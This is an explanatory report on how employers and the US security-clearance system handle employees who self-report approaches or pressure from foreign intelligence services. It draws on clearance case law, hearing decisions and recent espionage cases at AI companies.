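# Amnesty and No-Fault Disclosure for Employees Approached or Pressured by Foreign States

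## Why employees approached by a foreign state stay silent

Intelligence services often recruit people who already work inside the organisation they want to learn about. An employee with ordinary access can copy a file or describe a project over dinner without any hacking. An *approach* is an attempt by a foreign state or someone acting for it to recruit, question, pay or threaten such an employee. Much of this happens away from the workplace, in private messages or a phone call from a relative, so the employer may be unable to learn of it unless the employee speaks up. A *self-report* is the employee's own account of an approach, contact or threat, given before anyone confronts them about it.

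Governments and companies ask employees for self-reports, and because reporting is risky for the employee, some promise that those who do it will keep their jobs or their access. An engineer who tells the security department that a stranger offered money for information also reveals that a foreign service considers the engineer worth recruiting. The engineer may have to add that they answered the first few messages, or that their parents live in the country concerned. Staying silent does the engineer no immediate harm, and most of the trouble it causes comes later.

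### How an approach develops

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, published a bulletin on one common way that foreign states approach employees. As *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes it, Chinese military intelligence sets up cover companies that pass for consulting firms or think tanks, with respectable websites and addresses outside China. A fake recruiter contacts the target on LinkedIn or a job site, asks for an interview, and commissions a report on a fairly general subject. The recruiter then moves the conversation to a supposedly more secure messaging platform, and may pay hundreds or thousands of dollars through a third-party service or in cryptocurrency. The aim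 throughout is to obtain privileged military, political or economic information, though the first report need not include any.

ICIJ's own reporters received offers of this kind. A man calling himself William Harrison, of a Singapore firm, offered $300 plus bonuses for analytical articles. When he switched to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a different, Chinese name.

Roman Rozhavsky, who heads counterintelligence at the FBI, said in a 2026 video that recruiters follow the same sequence, first asking for a research paper or policy analysis and then for classified data or proprietary company information. According to a summary the law firm Steptoe wrote for its clients, he added that recruiters now use AI-generated personas and write flawless English, which removes one of the older warning signs. In 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, estimated that suspected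 Chinese operatives had approached up to 20,000 Britons online, according to *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

A personal relationship can have the same effect as a consulting contract. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) quotes Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, who said that an approach rarely opens with a request for secrets. It may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. The signs he listed are a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep secrets. By the time a security officer raises a concern, the target may be too attached to listen.

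Other approaches rely on threats. The fullest recent description comes from Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a US firm that advises on AI and national security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with intelligence professionals who had worked against Chinese operations. It describes pressure that typically begins with small penalties for relatives in China, such as lost access to healthcare or a blocked career. It can escalate to the confiscation of assets, the imprisonment or disappearance of relatives, and physical intimidation on US soil. One former official described a power cut that took most of the Berkeley campus offline. Chinese students in one dormitory panicked, the official said, because they had to check in at set times, and a missed check-in might mean that a mother's insulin did not arrive. This story passed from a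 dormitory adviser to a counterintelligence team and then to the official, so it deserves less weight than the general pattern, on which several interviewees agreed.

An employee under threat knows at once that something is wrong and has someone to protect. But an employee who accepted consulting work may have had no reason for suspicion until the third or fourth request, and by then has taken money from a stranger and perhaps written about their own field. *Partial compliance* means having done some of what the foreign state asked before reporting it. Given how these approaches work, a good share of the people with something worth reporting will probably have partially complied.

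### What a reporter stands to lose

| Possible loss | Who decides | What the employer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The job | The employer | Promise not to dismiss |
| Access to sensitive systems and projects | The employer (for classified work, the government too) | Promise to keep it, or to restore it after a review |
| Immigration status | The host country's immigration authorities | Support an application |
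| Liberty | Prosecutors and courts | Speak up for the reporter |
| Relatives' safety | The foreign state | Keep the report secret |

An employer controls only the employee's job and access, and even that control is less simple than it looks. In the United States, an employer may by default dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid, so a reassuring sentence in a staff handbook may offer little protection. A company that hears of a threat against an engineer's brother may also have good reason to take the engineer off its most sensitive project for a while. Such a *protective access change* is meant to reduce risk, not to punish, but it can look like punishment to the engineer and to colleagues who notice the absence.

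A foreign worker whose visa depends on the job can also lose the right to stay if dismissed, so what the company regards as an internal matter may send the worker back to the state that made the threat. To a prosecutor, an employee's report of paid work for a cover company is close to a confession. Employees with relatives abroad have to consider what could happen to them if the report becomes known, and even a sympathetic manager can do little about that risk.

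Policy proposals in Washington can also discourage employees from speaking up. Harris and Harris recommend an executive order that would let AI labs hire and dismiss staff based on background checks without facing wrongful-termination suits. The checks would include detailed questions about where a person's family lives. Harris and Harris also write that Chinese researchers have been invaluable to American AI. But a researcher with parents in Shanghai who reads the proposal would learn that family ties could be grounds for dismissal, and could sensibly decide to mention them as little as possible.

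### How a hidden contact becomes leverage

Silence benefits the foreign state because nobody interrupts the operation. Once an employee has hidden a contact, the recruiter can also blackmail them by threatening to send the messages and payment records to their employer.

A simple model shows how far such a threat can reach. Suppose the recruiter demands something and threatens exposure. The employee has three options:

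- comply, at a cost *D* (the risk and the guilt of doing what the recruiter asks);
- refuse and suffer exposure, at a cost *C*;
- go to the employer first, at a cost *R*.

An employee who weighs only these costs will comply whenever *D* is smaller than both *C* and *R*. The recruiter can therefore enforce demands only up to the lesser of *C* and *R*.

At the first contact, an employee has almost nothing to lose if the approach comes to light, because they have done nothing except read a message. Each thing they then do and hide gives them more to lose, so the foreign state can demand more and still expect them to comply. If the employer treats an unreported contact as an offence in itself, as the reporting rules for US security clearances can, the employee has much more to lose as soon as the reporting deadline passes, even though they have not yet given anything away.

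When employees who come forward face the same penalty as those who are caught, every increase in that penalty gives the recruiter more leverage. If the employer can keep the penalty for reporting low, the penalty for being caught can stay severe without having that effect. This depends on employees believing the promise of leniency, because they decide based on what they expect to happen. It also works much less well against threats to relatives, because the foreign state itself punishes the family of anyone who reports. The employer can reduce that harm only by making sure the state never finds out about the report.

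Real recruiters are presumably less mechanical than this, and they also lose a source by exposing one. Still, several features of the approaches above make sense as ways to increase *C*. The private messaging channel moves the conversation out of the employer's sight, and encouraging the target to keep secrets gives them something to hide. The Five Eyes agencies warned, as ICIJ reported, that recruiters may also coax targets into revealing compromising personal information.

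Concealment can add to the legal danger too. According to prosecutors, Ahmad Abouammo and a colleague, Alzabarah, passed Saudi officials non-public information about users, including dissidents, while working at Twitter. The Justice Department's case page for *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* records that prosecutors also charged Abouammo with obstruction of justice for allegedly giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official. Anyone in a similar position who is deciding whether to come forward has to consider the legal risk from lies already told as well as from the original act.

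Early reporting leaves the recruiter with nothing to threaten the employee with. The FDD brief retells a *New York Times* story about a staff member of the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, to whom a supposed Hong Kong consultancy offered $10,000 for insights into US policy. The staffer told his supervisors, and the committee authorised him to keep talking to the recruiter so that it could study the recruiter's methods. This was an unusually easy case, though, because the staffer had taken no money and his employer's work focused on Chinese influence. Cases in which people stayed silent mostly come to light through investigations, so nobody can say confidently what share of approaches goes unreported.

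### What an employer can offer

People tend to speak of "amnesty" for anyone who comes forward, and the word covers at least three offers that work quite differently.

A *no-fault promise* is a commitment not to penalise someone for reporting an approach in which they did nothing wrong. The congressional staffer needed only this. An employer gives up little by making the promise, since there is no misconduct to forgive, and in the model it keeps *R* near zero at the start. But it stops applying once the employee does something wrong, which can happen quickly. It does not cover an engineer who has written two paid reports for the consultancy and left them off the company's form for outside work.

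That engineer needs an *amnesty*, a commitment to waive or reduce penalties for something the reporter did wrong, such as hiding a contact or passing information. The employer may then have to keep someone who broke its rules, and other staff may conclude that a little undeclared consulting is safe if they confess in time. The employer can forgive only breaches of its own rules. If the reports contained trade secrets or controlled technology, the government decides whether to prosecute, and a company that implies otherwise misleads the employee.

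*Confidentiality* is a commitment about who will learn of the report, and it matters most to people under threat. An engineer whose brother has been visited by police in another country may have broken no rule and may trust the company not to dismiss anyone, but still fear that the foreign state will learn of the report. An employer can limit the number of people who know, but it cannot refuse a valid court order, and if the foreign state has recruited other employees, it cannot be sure who is reading the file. An *independent recipient*, a body outside the employer's chain of command, can take reports and withhold the reporter's name, but the employer then knows less about which systems to protect.

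The offers can conflict. A protective access change is hard to make without telling the reporter's manager something. An amnesty usually requires a full account, and a fuller account does more harm if it leaks.

### Why AI companies face the question now

AI companies hold secrets that several governments want and employ many people those governments can reach. In April 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine of these companies about Chinese espionage, citing an unnamed April 2025 report (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). The report's date and claims match the work of Harris and Harris, which likewise says that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of national policy and emphasizes family and financial ties to the mainland.

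Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year. A senior researcher at a leading US lab told them that well over half of the researchers there were born abroad and that a fairly high portion of staff were Chinese nationals. Harris and Harris conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading US labs. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* calls their work hawkish in tone. Most of their sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check much of the work. In their personnel chapter, they name no lab employee who gave in to pressure or reported it. The chapter is good evidence that experienced counterintelligence officers expect such pressure, but weaker evidence of how often it happens at AI labs.

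Their published recommendations on personnel cover vetting, monitoring and faster clearances but offer nothing to a researcher who comes forward. They also quote a former researcher who said labs were trying to crack down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. If that is right, an employee who distrusts the company's security team may also hesitate to call the FBI.

By October 2026, OpenAI had warned employees that spies might target them, including through sexual advances, according to a newspaper report summarised in dpa-AFX's *Presse* (2026). The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) described counterintelligence training at OpenAI and other leading firms that covers such "honeypots". This training helps people recognise an approach, but whether they then report it depends on what they expect to happen to them.

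The warnings coincided with the arrest on October 9, 2026 of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. Kanchwala (2026) describes the criminal complaint in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. On September 30, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had installed it around September 28 and that its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors say that Alfozan had no authority to enter the room, that he went in on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television, and that security staff found a second, similar recorder the same day in a bag with his wallet and ID.

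Prosecutors charged Alfozan with a single count of "using or endeavoring to use a device to intercept oral communications", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), quoting the Justice Department. They have not charged him with espionage or with acting as a foreign agent. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese-language article that relays the *Wall Street Journal*. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. OpenAI dismissed him on the day of his arrest.

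Prosecutors arguing against bail cited Alfozan's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, and on October 19 a judge ordered him held as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026). According to a court filing that *WIRED* obtained and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) summarises, prosecutors allege that the royal wrote to Alfozan on WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026 and was recruiting him for a job on a forthcoming Saudi AI initiative. His lawyers disputed that he would flee, and by November 25 he was free on bond (Combs, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026).

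None of this shows that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked for a recording, and no court has yet tested the allegations. The alleged messages still matter to employers because some approaches begin with a job offer from home, which is lawful and must be fairly common for foreign engineers in AI. A company that wants to hear about such offers before they become anything more has to persuade engineers that mentioning one will not make them suspects, and an arrest like this makes that harder. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) drew a different lesson, that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

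The companies are certainly spending on security staff. Reuters compiled figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforce data, and Ma reports them:

| Company | Counterintelligence hires, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to mid-November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 |

Hiring at both Anthropic and OpenAI more than doubled in a year, according to Revelio's counts, which depend on how it sorts job titles. Some of the new staff will monitor their colleagues. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for such "internal risk" roles. If the same team also receives self-reports, an employee who wants advice about a strange message has to take it to the people whose job is to find insider threats.

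Anthropic also told investors about the danger in the securities filing it made before its stock-market listing in November 2026. The company wrote that it had already been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". By Constantin's account, it also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. It described that pressure as something that could happen, and companies list many such risks in these filings, so the warning is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic has come under pressure. Better vetting can catch a false applicant before they start work, but it does much less for an honest employee whose family receives a visit two years later. The company may well not know of that visit unless the employee mentions it.

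## Self-reporting in the US security clearance system

Several million people in the United States hold a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information, and many of them work for private contractors. They must report any foreign approach to a security officer. The government publishes the rules it uses to assess people who report, along with judges' decisions in disputed cases, so outsiders can see what happened to some of them.

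The Director of National Intelligence issues the rules as Security Executive Agent. Directive 3 lists what clearance holders must report, and Directive 4 sets out how officials decide who may get or keep a clearance. Both took effect in June 2017.

### What clearance holders must report

Under Security Executive Agent Directive 3, everyone with a clearance must report unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve "bonds of affection, personal obligation, or intimate contact", and any contact with a foreign national that involves exchanging personal information. Casual public contact is exempt. Private trips abroad generally need approval in advance.

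Holders of Secret and Top Secret clearances must also report any attempt to get classified or legally protected information out of them by "elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement". The report should give the date, the people involved, the method of contact and the type of information sought. The same lists of reportable events include arrests, debts more than 120 days overdue, and treatment for alcohol or drugs. Top Secret holders must also report foreign bank accounts, marriages and unusual gains of $10,000 or more. Holders should report a listed activity before they take part in it or, failing that, as soon as possible after it starts. They can lose their clearance if they fail to make a required report.

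These rules work better against a clumsy approach than a patient one. A fake recruiter first commissions a general essay that contains nothing classified, and if the recruiter poses as an American, the target has no obvious reason to think the rule about foreign nationals applies either. The target may not realize they have a duty to report until the recruiter asks for something secret, and by then they may have partly complied with the recruiter's requests.

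Directive 3 also requires clearance holders to report one another for unexplained wealth, alcohol abuse, criminal conduct and several other things, so someone who hides an approach cannot count on colleagues to stay silent.

### What a report earns

The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints Directive 4, which groups security concerns under thirteen guidelines. Each guideline lists facts that could disqualify a person, followed by *mitigating conditions*, facts that officials may weigh against the concern.

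The foreign influence guideline contains the closest thing in the clearance system to a no-fault promise. It counts in a person's favor if they "promptly complied with existing agency requirements" on reporting "contacts, requests, or threats from persons, groups, or organizations from a foreign country".

The personal conduct guideline comes closer to an amnesty. A person who hid or falsified something may get credit for "prompt, good-faith efforts to correct the omission, concealment, or falsification" if they made them "before being confronted with the facts". The employee cannot know when this deadline will fall, because it depends on what investigators have found and when they choose to raise it. Neither condition defines "prompt" as a number of days.

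A few other provisions could help someone who has partially complied. The guideline on allegiance allows for a person who did not know of an organisation's unlawful aims and cut ties on learning of them. Under the personal conduct guideline, officials may excuse someone who kept quiet on the advice of a lawyer or security adviser, then cooperated fully after learning they should have spoken up. When officials learn something worrying about a current clearance holder, they should consider whether the person volunteered it and whether to suspend the clearance while they decide. A voluntary report can therefore lead quite quickly to a loss of access.

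None of this guarantees that someone who self-reports will keep their clearance. Officials weigh the mitigating conditions against everything else they know about the person, and under Directive 4 they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. The directive also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

The weighing is hardest on people under threat. Suppose an engineer reports that police in another country have visited her brother. She has done what the rules require, and her promptness counts in her favor. But she has also given the government good evidence that a foreign state can put pressure on her through her family, which is a reason for concern under the foreign influence guideline. Reporting the pressure does not remove it, so an official could believe her completely and still decide that she should not have access.

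### From the security officer to a hearing

For a contractor's employee, a report that leads to a dispute usually goes through these steps:

1. The employee tells the facility security officer, who runs the contractor's security programme.
2. The security officer informs the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles clearances for defence contractors. Directive 3 tells agencies to share relevant reports with counterintelligence, insider-threat and law-enforcement officials, so the matter is unlikely to stay in one office.
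3. Investigators may interview the employee, and sometimes friends or colleagues as well.
4. Officials decide how serious the concern is. They may drop it, continue the clearance with a warning, or continue it with measures to manage the risk. Otherwise they send the employee a *statement of reasons*, which lists the allegations against them.
5. The employee answers the allegations and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which is part of the Defense Department.
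6. The losing side may go to that office's appeal board, which asks whether the evidence supports the judge's findings and whether the conclusions are arbitrary.

At the hearing, the government must support disputed facts with "substantial evidence", which means "more than a scintilla but less than a preponderance". The employee must then show why the clearance should continue. *DOHA Hearings*, Jones's guide on a recruitment site for cleared workers, describes a software engineer who received a statement of reasons on May 9, 2025 and lost her case 266 days later. A government shutdown accounted for 43 of those days. The hearings office publishes no average, so it is unclear whether this is typical. The count leaves out the time between the first report and the statement of reasons, which can be much longer.

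Someone who loses a clearance case inside the Defense Department can do little in court. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Navy submarine base in Washington State, lost his job in 1983 after the Navy refused him a clearance. The Navy cited his criminal convictions, including two he had left off his application, and his own statements about past drinking problems. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review the procedure behind such a dismissal but not the Navy's judgment of Egan. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance and that these decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". He added that a refusal might rest on something other than conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country.

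Courts have since applied *Egan* to claims of discrimination and retaliation. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then fired him because his job required a clearance. Lee argued that the FBI had really acted because of his race, his national origin and things he had said. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, the federal appeals court in Washington held, in an opinion by Katsas, that *Egan* prevented judges from considering any of these claims. In April 2026 another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, similarly rejected a job applicant's claim that the government had delayed his clearance to punish him for earlier discrimination complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026).

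A recent ruling for Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, leaves slightly more room for courts to review clearance revocations. The government revoked Zaid's clearance without any individual review. In December 2025 the US District Court for the District of Columbia stressed that officials may not use their power to retaliate against people for speech (*Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, 2025). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, the court reasoned that judges may examine how the government revoked a clearance, even though they may not second-guess a prediction about national security. The government appealed, and the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation that supports Zaid, listed the appeal as argued on May 14, 2026 and awaiting decision.

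Even if Zaid's victory survives, it would probably not help most people who report a foreign approach, because they normally get an individual review in which they can answer the allegations before a judge. They would more likely object that the government gave their honesty too little weight, and *Egan* leaves that judgement to the government.

### A report made the next day

In late June 2010 the FBI arrested ten people alleged to be working secretly for Russia in the United States. Metz (2013), in *ISCR Case No. 11-14872*, describes how a consultant at a defence contractor learned from the news on June 29 that one of them had worked for a travel agency owned by a Russian friend the consultant knew from university. He did not recognise the name, so he looked for a photograph online and realised that he had met the man three times. Twice they had sat at opposite ends of a restaurant or bar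 table. The third time, three days before the news broke, they had watched a World Cup match together and talked about soccer.

He told his facility security officer the next day. The officer also recorded details of the consultant's other Russian friends, whom he had not thought to report, and advised him to avoid them for the time being. About five or six weeks later, FBI agents interviewed him for half an hour in a coffee shop. When he asked whether he could see his friends again, they said he could and told him "those guys are clean."

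In October 2012, twenty-eight months after his report, the Defense Department sent him a statement of reasons. It listed the three meetings, the friend's travel agency, his Russian friends in the United States, and a six-week trip to Russia in 2002. He had declared that trip when he applied for his clearance in 2006, and the government had granted the clearance anyway.

Metz, the administrative judge, held a hearing in January 2013 and in April found for the consultant on every allegation. In Metz's view, the government had failed to make out a case. It was hardly bad judgement to meet a man whose success depended on hiding who he was, and once the consultant had grounds for suspicion, he checked the facts and reported them immediately. Metz applied the mitigating condition for prompt reporting, which was already in the 2006 guidelines, and noted that nobody seemed to have given the consultant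 clear guidance on which contacts to report. The consultant's manager recommended him for the clearance partly because he had come forward.

The rules worked, and the consultant kept his job and clearance. But his report set off an investigation that took two years and nine months to resolve and required a lawyer and a hearing. If he had kept quiet, he might never have been asked about the three social occasions, although the FBI had been watching the agent and might have found him that way. A colleague who followed the case could reasonably have been discouraged from reporting a similar contact, even though the consultant won.

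### A report made by someone else

A clearance holder who reports nothing can still face an inquiry. *ISCR Case No. 23-01442* (Foreman, 2025) concerned a retired military officer who made no self-report and, according to the judge's findings, had nothing to report. He was the acting chief executive of one of two American subsidiaries of a foreign aerospace company. The subsidiaries competed for business, and relations between them were hostile.

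On October 5, 2020, the security officer of the rival subsidiary told DCSA that a foreign national had tried to obtain classified military information through him. According to that report, someone had asked for classified documents connected with a request for proposals, and a security official had approved the executive's access before realising that the rules on foreign-owned companies did not allow it. The official withdrew the approval, and the executive never received the information.

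DCSA sent him a statement of reasons on December 18, 2023, more than three years later. He answered within three weeks and denied everything. Government lawyers were ready to proceed in September 2024, but the hearings office did not assign the case to a judge until April 2025. The hearing took place on May 29, and Judge LeRoy Foreman ruled on June 30, 2025, nearly four years and nine months after the accusation, that he could keep his clearance.

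The rival's security officer declined to testify and had bypassed the executive's company, which had a special committee to investigate suspected violations. Foreman accepted the written report, including its hearsay, as substantial evidence, but gave it little weight against the executive's testimony. It helped that the executive was open at the hearing, where he volunteered that an affair had ended his marriage.

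The case shows how little evidence it takes to start the process and how slowly it can move even when the accusation is weak. It also offers self-reporters some encouragement. The man volunteered that he had had an affair, the sort of secret a recruiter might hope to exploit, and the admission made the judge more inclined to believe him.

### When part of the story comes late

In *ISCR Case No. 22-02129*, Ross (2025) denied a clearance to a woman who had promptly reported an approach by Chinese state security. She had grown up in China, served in the US Army and become a branch chief at a Defense Department intelligence agency. In 2017 she wanted to transfer an inheritance of at least $250,000 to the United States, but Chinese rules limited transfers to $50,000 a year. A friend she knew mainly online arranged for an unnamed business contact to send the whole sum to her American account, and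 she repaid the friend over time.

During the same trip, officers of China's Ministry of State Security questioned her about her work. She told them she worked for the State Department and had no access to classified information. They also mentioned her aunt and uncle, which frightened her. When she got home, she reported the encounter to her agency, as the rules required.

By her account, the security representative who debriefed her demanded to know why she had lied to the Chinese officers. She felt blamed and became too scared to mention the friend who had moved the money. She testified that she expected to lose her job if she did. The record contains only her version of this conversation, so it is hard to know how harsh the representative was.

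She repeated the omission in interviews with several agencies in 2018 and 2019 because she did not want to change her story. She told the FBI the truth after failing a polygraph. Her agency dismissed her in 2019. She later found work with another contractor and applied for a clearance again. DCSA sent a statement of reasons in June 2024, and Judge Wilford Ross ruled against her on December 2, 2025.

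Ross found that the mitigating condition for correcting an omission did not apply, because she had confessed only after investigators caught her. He did not discuss the separate condition for promptly reporting a foreign contact in his decision. The allegations even include her statement that Chinese officers had approached her, which Ross noted was true. He was clearly more troubled by two years of lies from an experienced intelligence professional than by the approach itself.

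She needed only a no-fault promise to report her encounter with the Chinese officers, and she did report it, as employees are supposed to. But the money transfer broke Chinese currency rules, as she understood them, and left her in debt to people the US government would want to know about, so she would have needed something like an amnesty to disclose it safely. Because both happened on the same trip, a full account of the encounter risked exposing the transfer, and a frightened person in that position may well report only the part that seems safe.

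The outcome of another case depended on a gap of about a month. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 23-00544* (2024) concerns a contractor's specialist who met a Chinese woman through a dating website in February 2018. Her first question was about his employer. On their second date she told him she was in the country illegally. He reported this to his security officer, who warned that he would probably lose his job if the relationship continued. She then said she had been joking and showed him a permanent resident card.

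He kept seeing her and kept reporting. In about four meetings with FBI agents in late 2018, he described some forty warning signs, including her attempts to recruit him to work in China and emails containing malware. The agents advised him to end the relationship. In December he ended it, moved to another state and took a new job.

In April 2019 she contacted him again and said she wanted to have a baby with him. He flew to see her without telling the FBI or his new employer, and she became pregnant. When she moved in with him that May, he told his security officer but did not mention his earlier suspicions. They married that summer. In August he reported that he believed his wife was a spy. FBI agents came to his workplace and barred him from his work area, and the contractor dismissed him shortly afterwards. He was out of work for a year.

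He told his next employer everything when he started in April 2021, and followed its security officer's plan to manage the risk. The officer later testified for him. The judge described him as an "upstanding and loyal American" but denied him a clearance in July 2024. She thought he had reported diligently until April 2019. She also thought his former wife could put pressure on him through their son, so he might have lost even with a perfect reporting record.

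On appeal he argued that he had already reported the woman in 2018 and did not need to report her again when she got back in touch. The appeal board disagreed and upheld the denial in September 2024. It found that Directive 3 required him to report contact with someone he suspected of working for a foreign intelligence service, and that his reports to the FBI and a previous employer did not fulfil his duty to report to his new employer.

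| Clearance holder | First relevant report | Statement of reasons | Judge's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant who met a Russian agent | June 2010, his own | October 2012 | April 2013 | Kept clearance |
| Aerospace executive | October 2020, by a rival's security officer | December 2023 | June 2025 | Kept clearance |
| Intelligence branch chief | 2017, her own but incomplete | June 2024 | December 2025 | Denied |
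| Specialist who married a suspected spy | 2018, his own, with a gap in 2019 | April 2023 | July 2024 | Denied, and lost on appeal |

These four cases cannot show how risky it is to report an approach. The hearings office receives a case only after officials have decided that something is wrong, so its decisions never include people whose reports caused no trouble. The great majority of reports may end that way, but employees who want to know what happens to people who come forward can read only about the disputed cases.

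Dismissal also follows different rules from the clearance decision. The contractor did not have to wait for a judge before dismissing the specialist, who lost his job in 2019, almost four years before he received a statement of reasons. A later ruling in his favour would have restored his eligibility for classified work, but a clearance judge cannot order an employer to rehire someone.

### How continuous vetting changes the choice

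For decades the government reinvestigated clearance holders at fixed intervals, typically every five years for Top Secret and every ten for Secret. It has been replacing that system with *continuous vetting*, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to anything new. The Defense Department finished enrolling its clearance holders in 2021.

Continuous vetting makes it harder to keep quiet about anything that leaves a record. An unreported arrest might once have gone unnoticed for several years, until the next investigation. Now an alert may reach officials before the employee reports the arrest. Employees therefore have a strong reason to report arrests and debts quickly, since officials will probably learn of them anyway.

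A private conversation with a recruiter produces no court record or credit report. Continuous vetting may detect some of its consequences, such as an unexplained deposit, but has no obvious way of finding the first message or a threat to a relative. None of the four cases above began with an automated alert, although a check on suspicious transfers might well have flagged at least $250,000 arriving from China.

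Directive 4 gives credit to employees who have hidden something if they correct the omission before anyone confronts them with the facts. On a plain reading, an alert from the computer checks does not by itself end that opportunity, since officials may hold the information for some time before raising it. But the more records the computers check, the sooner a confrontation is likely to come, and employees cannot tell whether an alert has already gone out. Some will hurry to confess, while others may assume that they are too late and say nothing.

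### Removing the reason to hide

The government has twice tried to deal with the fear of disclosure more directly. The first attempt concerned gay employees. President Eisenhower's 1953 order on the security of government employment listed "sexual perversion" among the grounds for concern, and for decades agencies used such rules to dismiss gay staff or refuse them clearances. Officials often argued that gay employees were vulnerable to blackmail, but the government had created much of that vulnerability itself, because a blackmailer could threaten to tell an employer who would fire them.

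In August 1995 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12968, which banned discrimination based on sexual orientation in access to classified information. Directive 4 retains the rule and forbids officials to draw an adverse inference from orientation alone, as the Department of Energy text shows. Employees who had hidden their orientation did not have to come forward and trust officials to be lenient, because it no longer counted against them. In terms of the earlier model, the order reduced the cost of exposure, *C*, which removed much of the blackmailer's leverage.

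The promise could not remove all of that leverage. A person might still fear the reaction of family or neighbours. The promise also covered only access to secrets, and the armed forces continued to discharge openly gay service members until September 2011. For sixteen years, a gay soldier could therefore be eligible for a clearance and still lose a career by being open.

This policy is hard to extend to employees approached by foreign states. The government lost nothing by ignoring sexual orientation, because it had no bearing on whether someone could keep a secret, but a relationship with a foreign intelligence officer clearly does. Family abroad falls in between. Directive 4 rules out discrimination by national origin, but it lets officials treat contact with a foreign relative as a concern if that contact makes pressure on the employee more likely.

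The second attempt concerns mental health. Many clearance holders have feared that seeing a therapist would end their careers. Directive 4 says that officials may not draw a negative inference "solely on the basis of mental health counseling", and DCSA has published figures to persuade people that officials follow this rule. By its count, officials made about 5.4 million clearance decisions between 2012 and 2020. Some 97,000 cases involved psychological issues, but only 62 of those, or fewer than one in 1,500, led to the loss or denial of a clearance on psychological grounds alone.

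The figures are reassuring, but they count only losses "on psychological grounds alone." The 62 leave out anyone whose condition counted against them alongside debts or drinking, and anyone who kept a clearance after months of suspension. The figures also don't measure how many people avoided treatment out of fear. An employee can still learn more from them than from a general assurance that seeking help is safe, because they give both the number of cases and the number of losses. Someone deciding whether to mention a recruiter's messages would want the same two numbers for people who reported foreign approaches, but the government does not appear to have published them.

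## People who confessed to their own service

Most clearance holders who report a contact risk their job, but someone who has already passed secrets to a foreign state risks decades in prison, which even a sympathetic employer can do little to prevent. Such a person needs an amnesty from whoever controls the prosecution, and the officials who hear a confession often lack that control. In 1981, 1986 and 2017, three Americans with Soviet or Chinese contacts talked to their own government, with very different results.

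### A deal made by telephone

Second Lieutenant Christopher Cooke was the deputy commander of a Titan missile crew at McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas. In late April 1981 the Air Force Office of Special Investigations (OSI) told his superiors at Strategic Air Command that he had visited the Soviet embassy in Washington, apparently in connection with his political science studies. OSI wanted to cancel his leave. According to Judge Cook's dissent in *Cooke v. Orser* (1982), the command refused because rescheduling the whole crew's leave would have been hard, and told OSI to watch Cooke instead. OSI lost track of him, and on May 2 he went back to the embassy.

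On May 5 General Richard Ellis, who led the command, ordered OSI to pick Cooke up, saying "we must find out what damage he has done to the country." Ellis was also the *convening authority*, the commander who decides whether to send a service member to a court-martial, and he held the power to grant immunity. He left the legal side of the case to his chief lawyer, Brigadier General Claude Teagarden.

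Fletcher's lead opinion in *Cooke v. Orser* reproduces the trial judge's findings on what happened next. Agents questioned Cooke for about four days without a lawyer and without the rights warning that military law requires before anyone questions a suspect. Charles Torpy, an OSI official, wanted the warning omitted because the interview would stop if Cooke asked for a lawyer, and Teagarden reluctantly agreed. Torpy then told the lead interrogator, Lieutenant Colonel Jerome Hoffman, that the command had no interest in prosecuting. Nobody at the command had said so, but the agents repeated it to Cooke.

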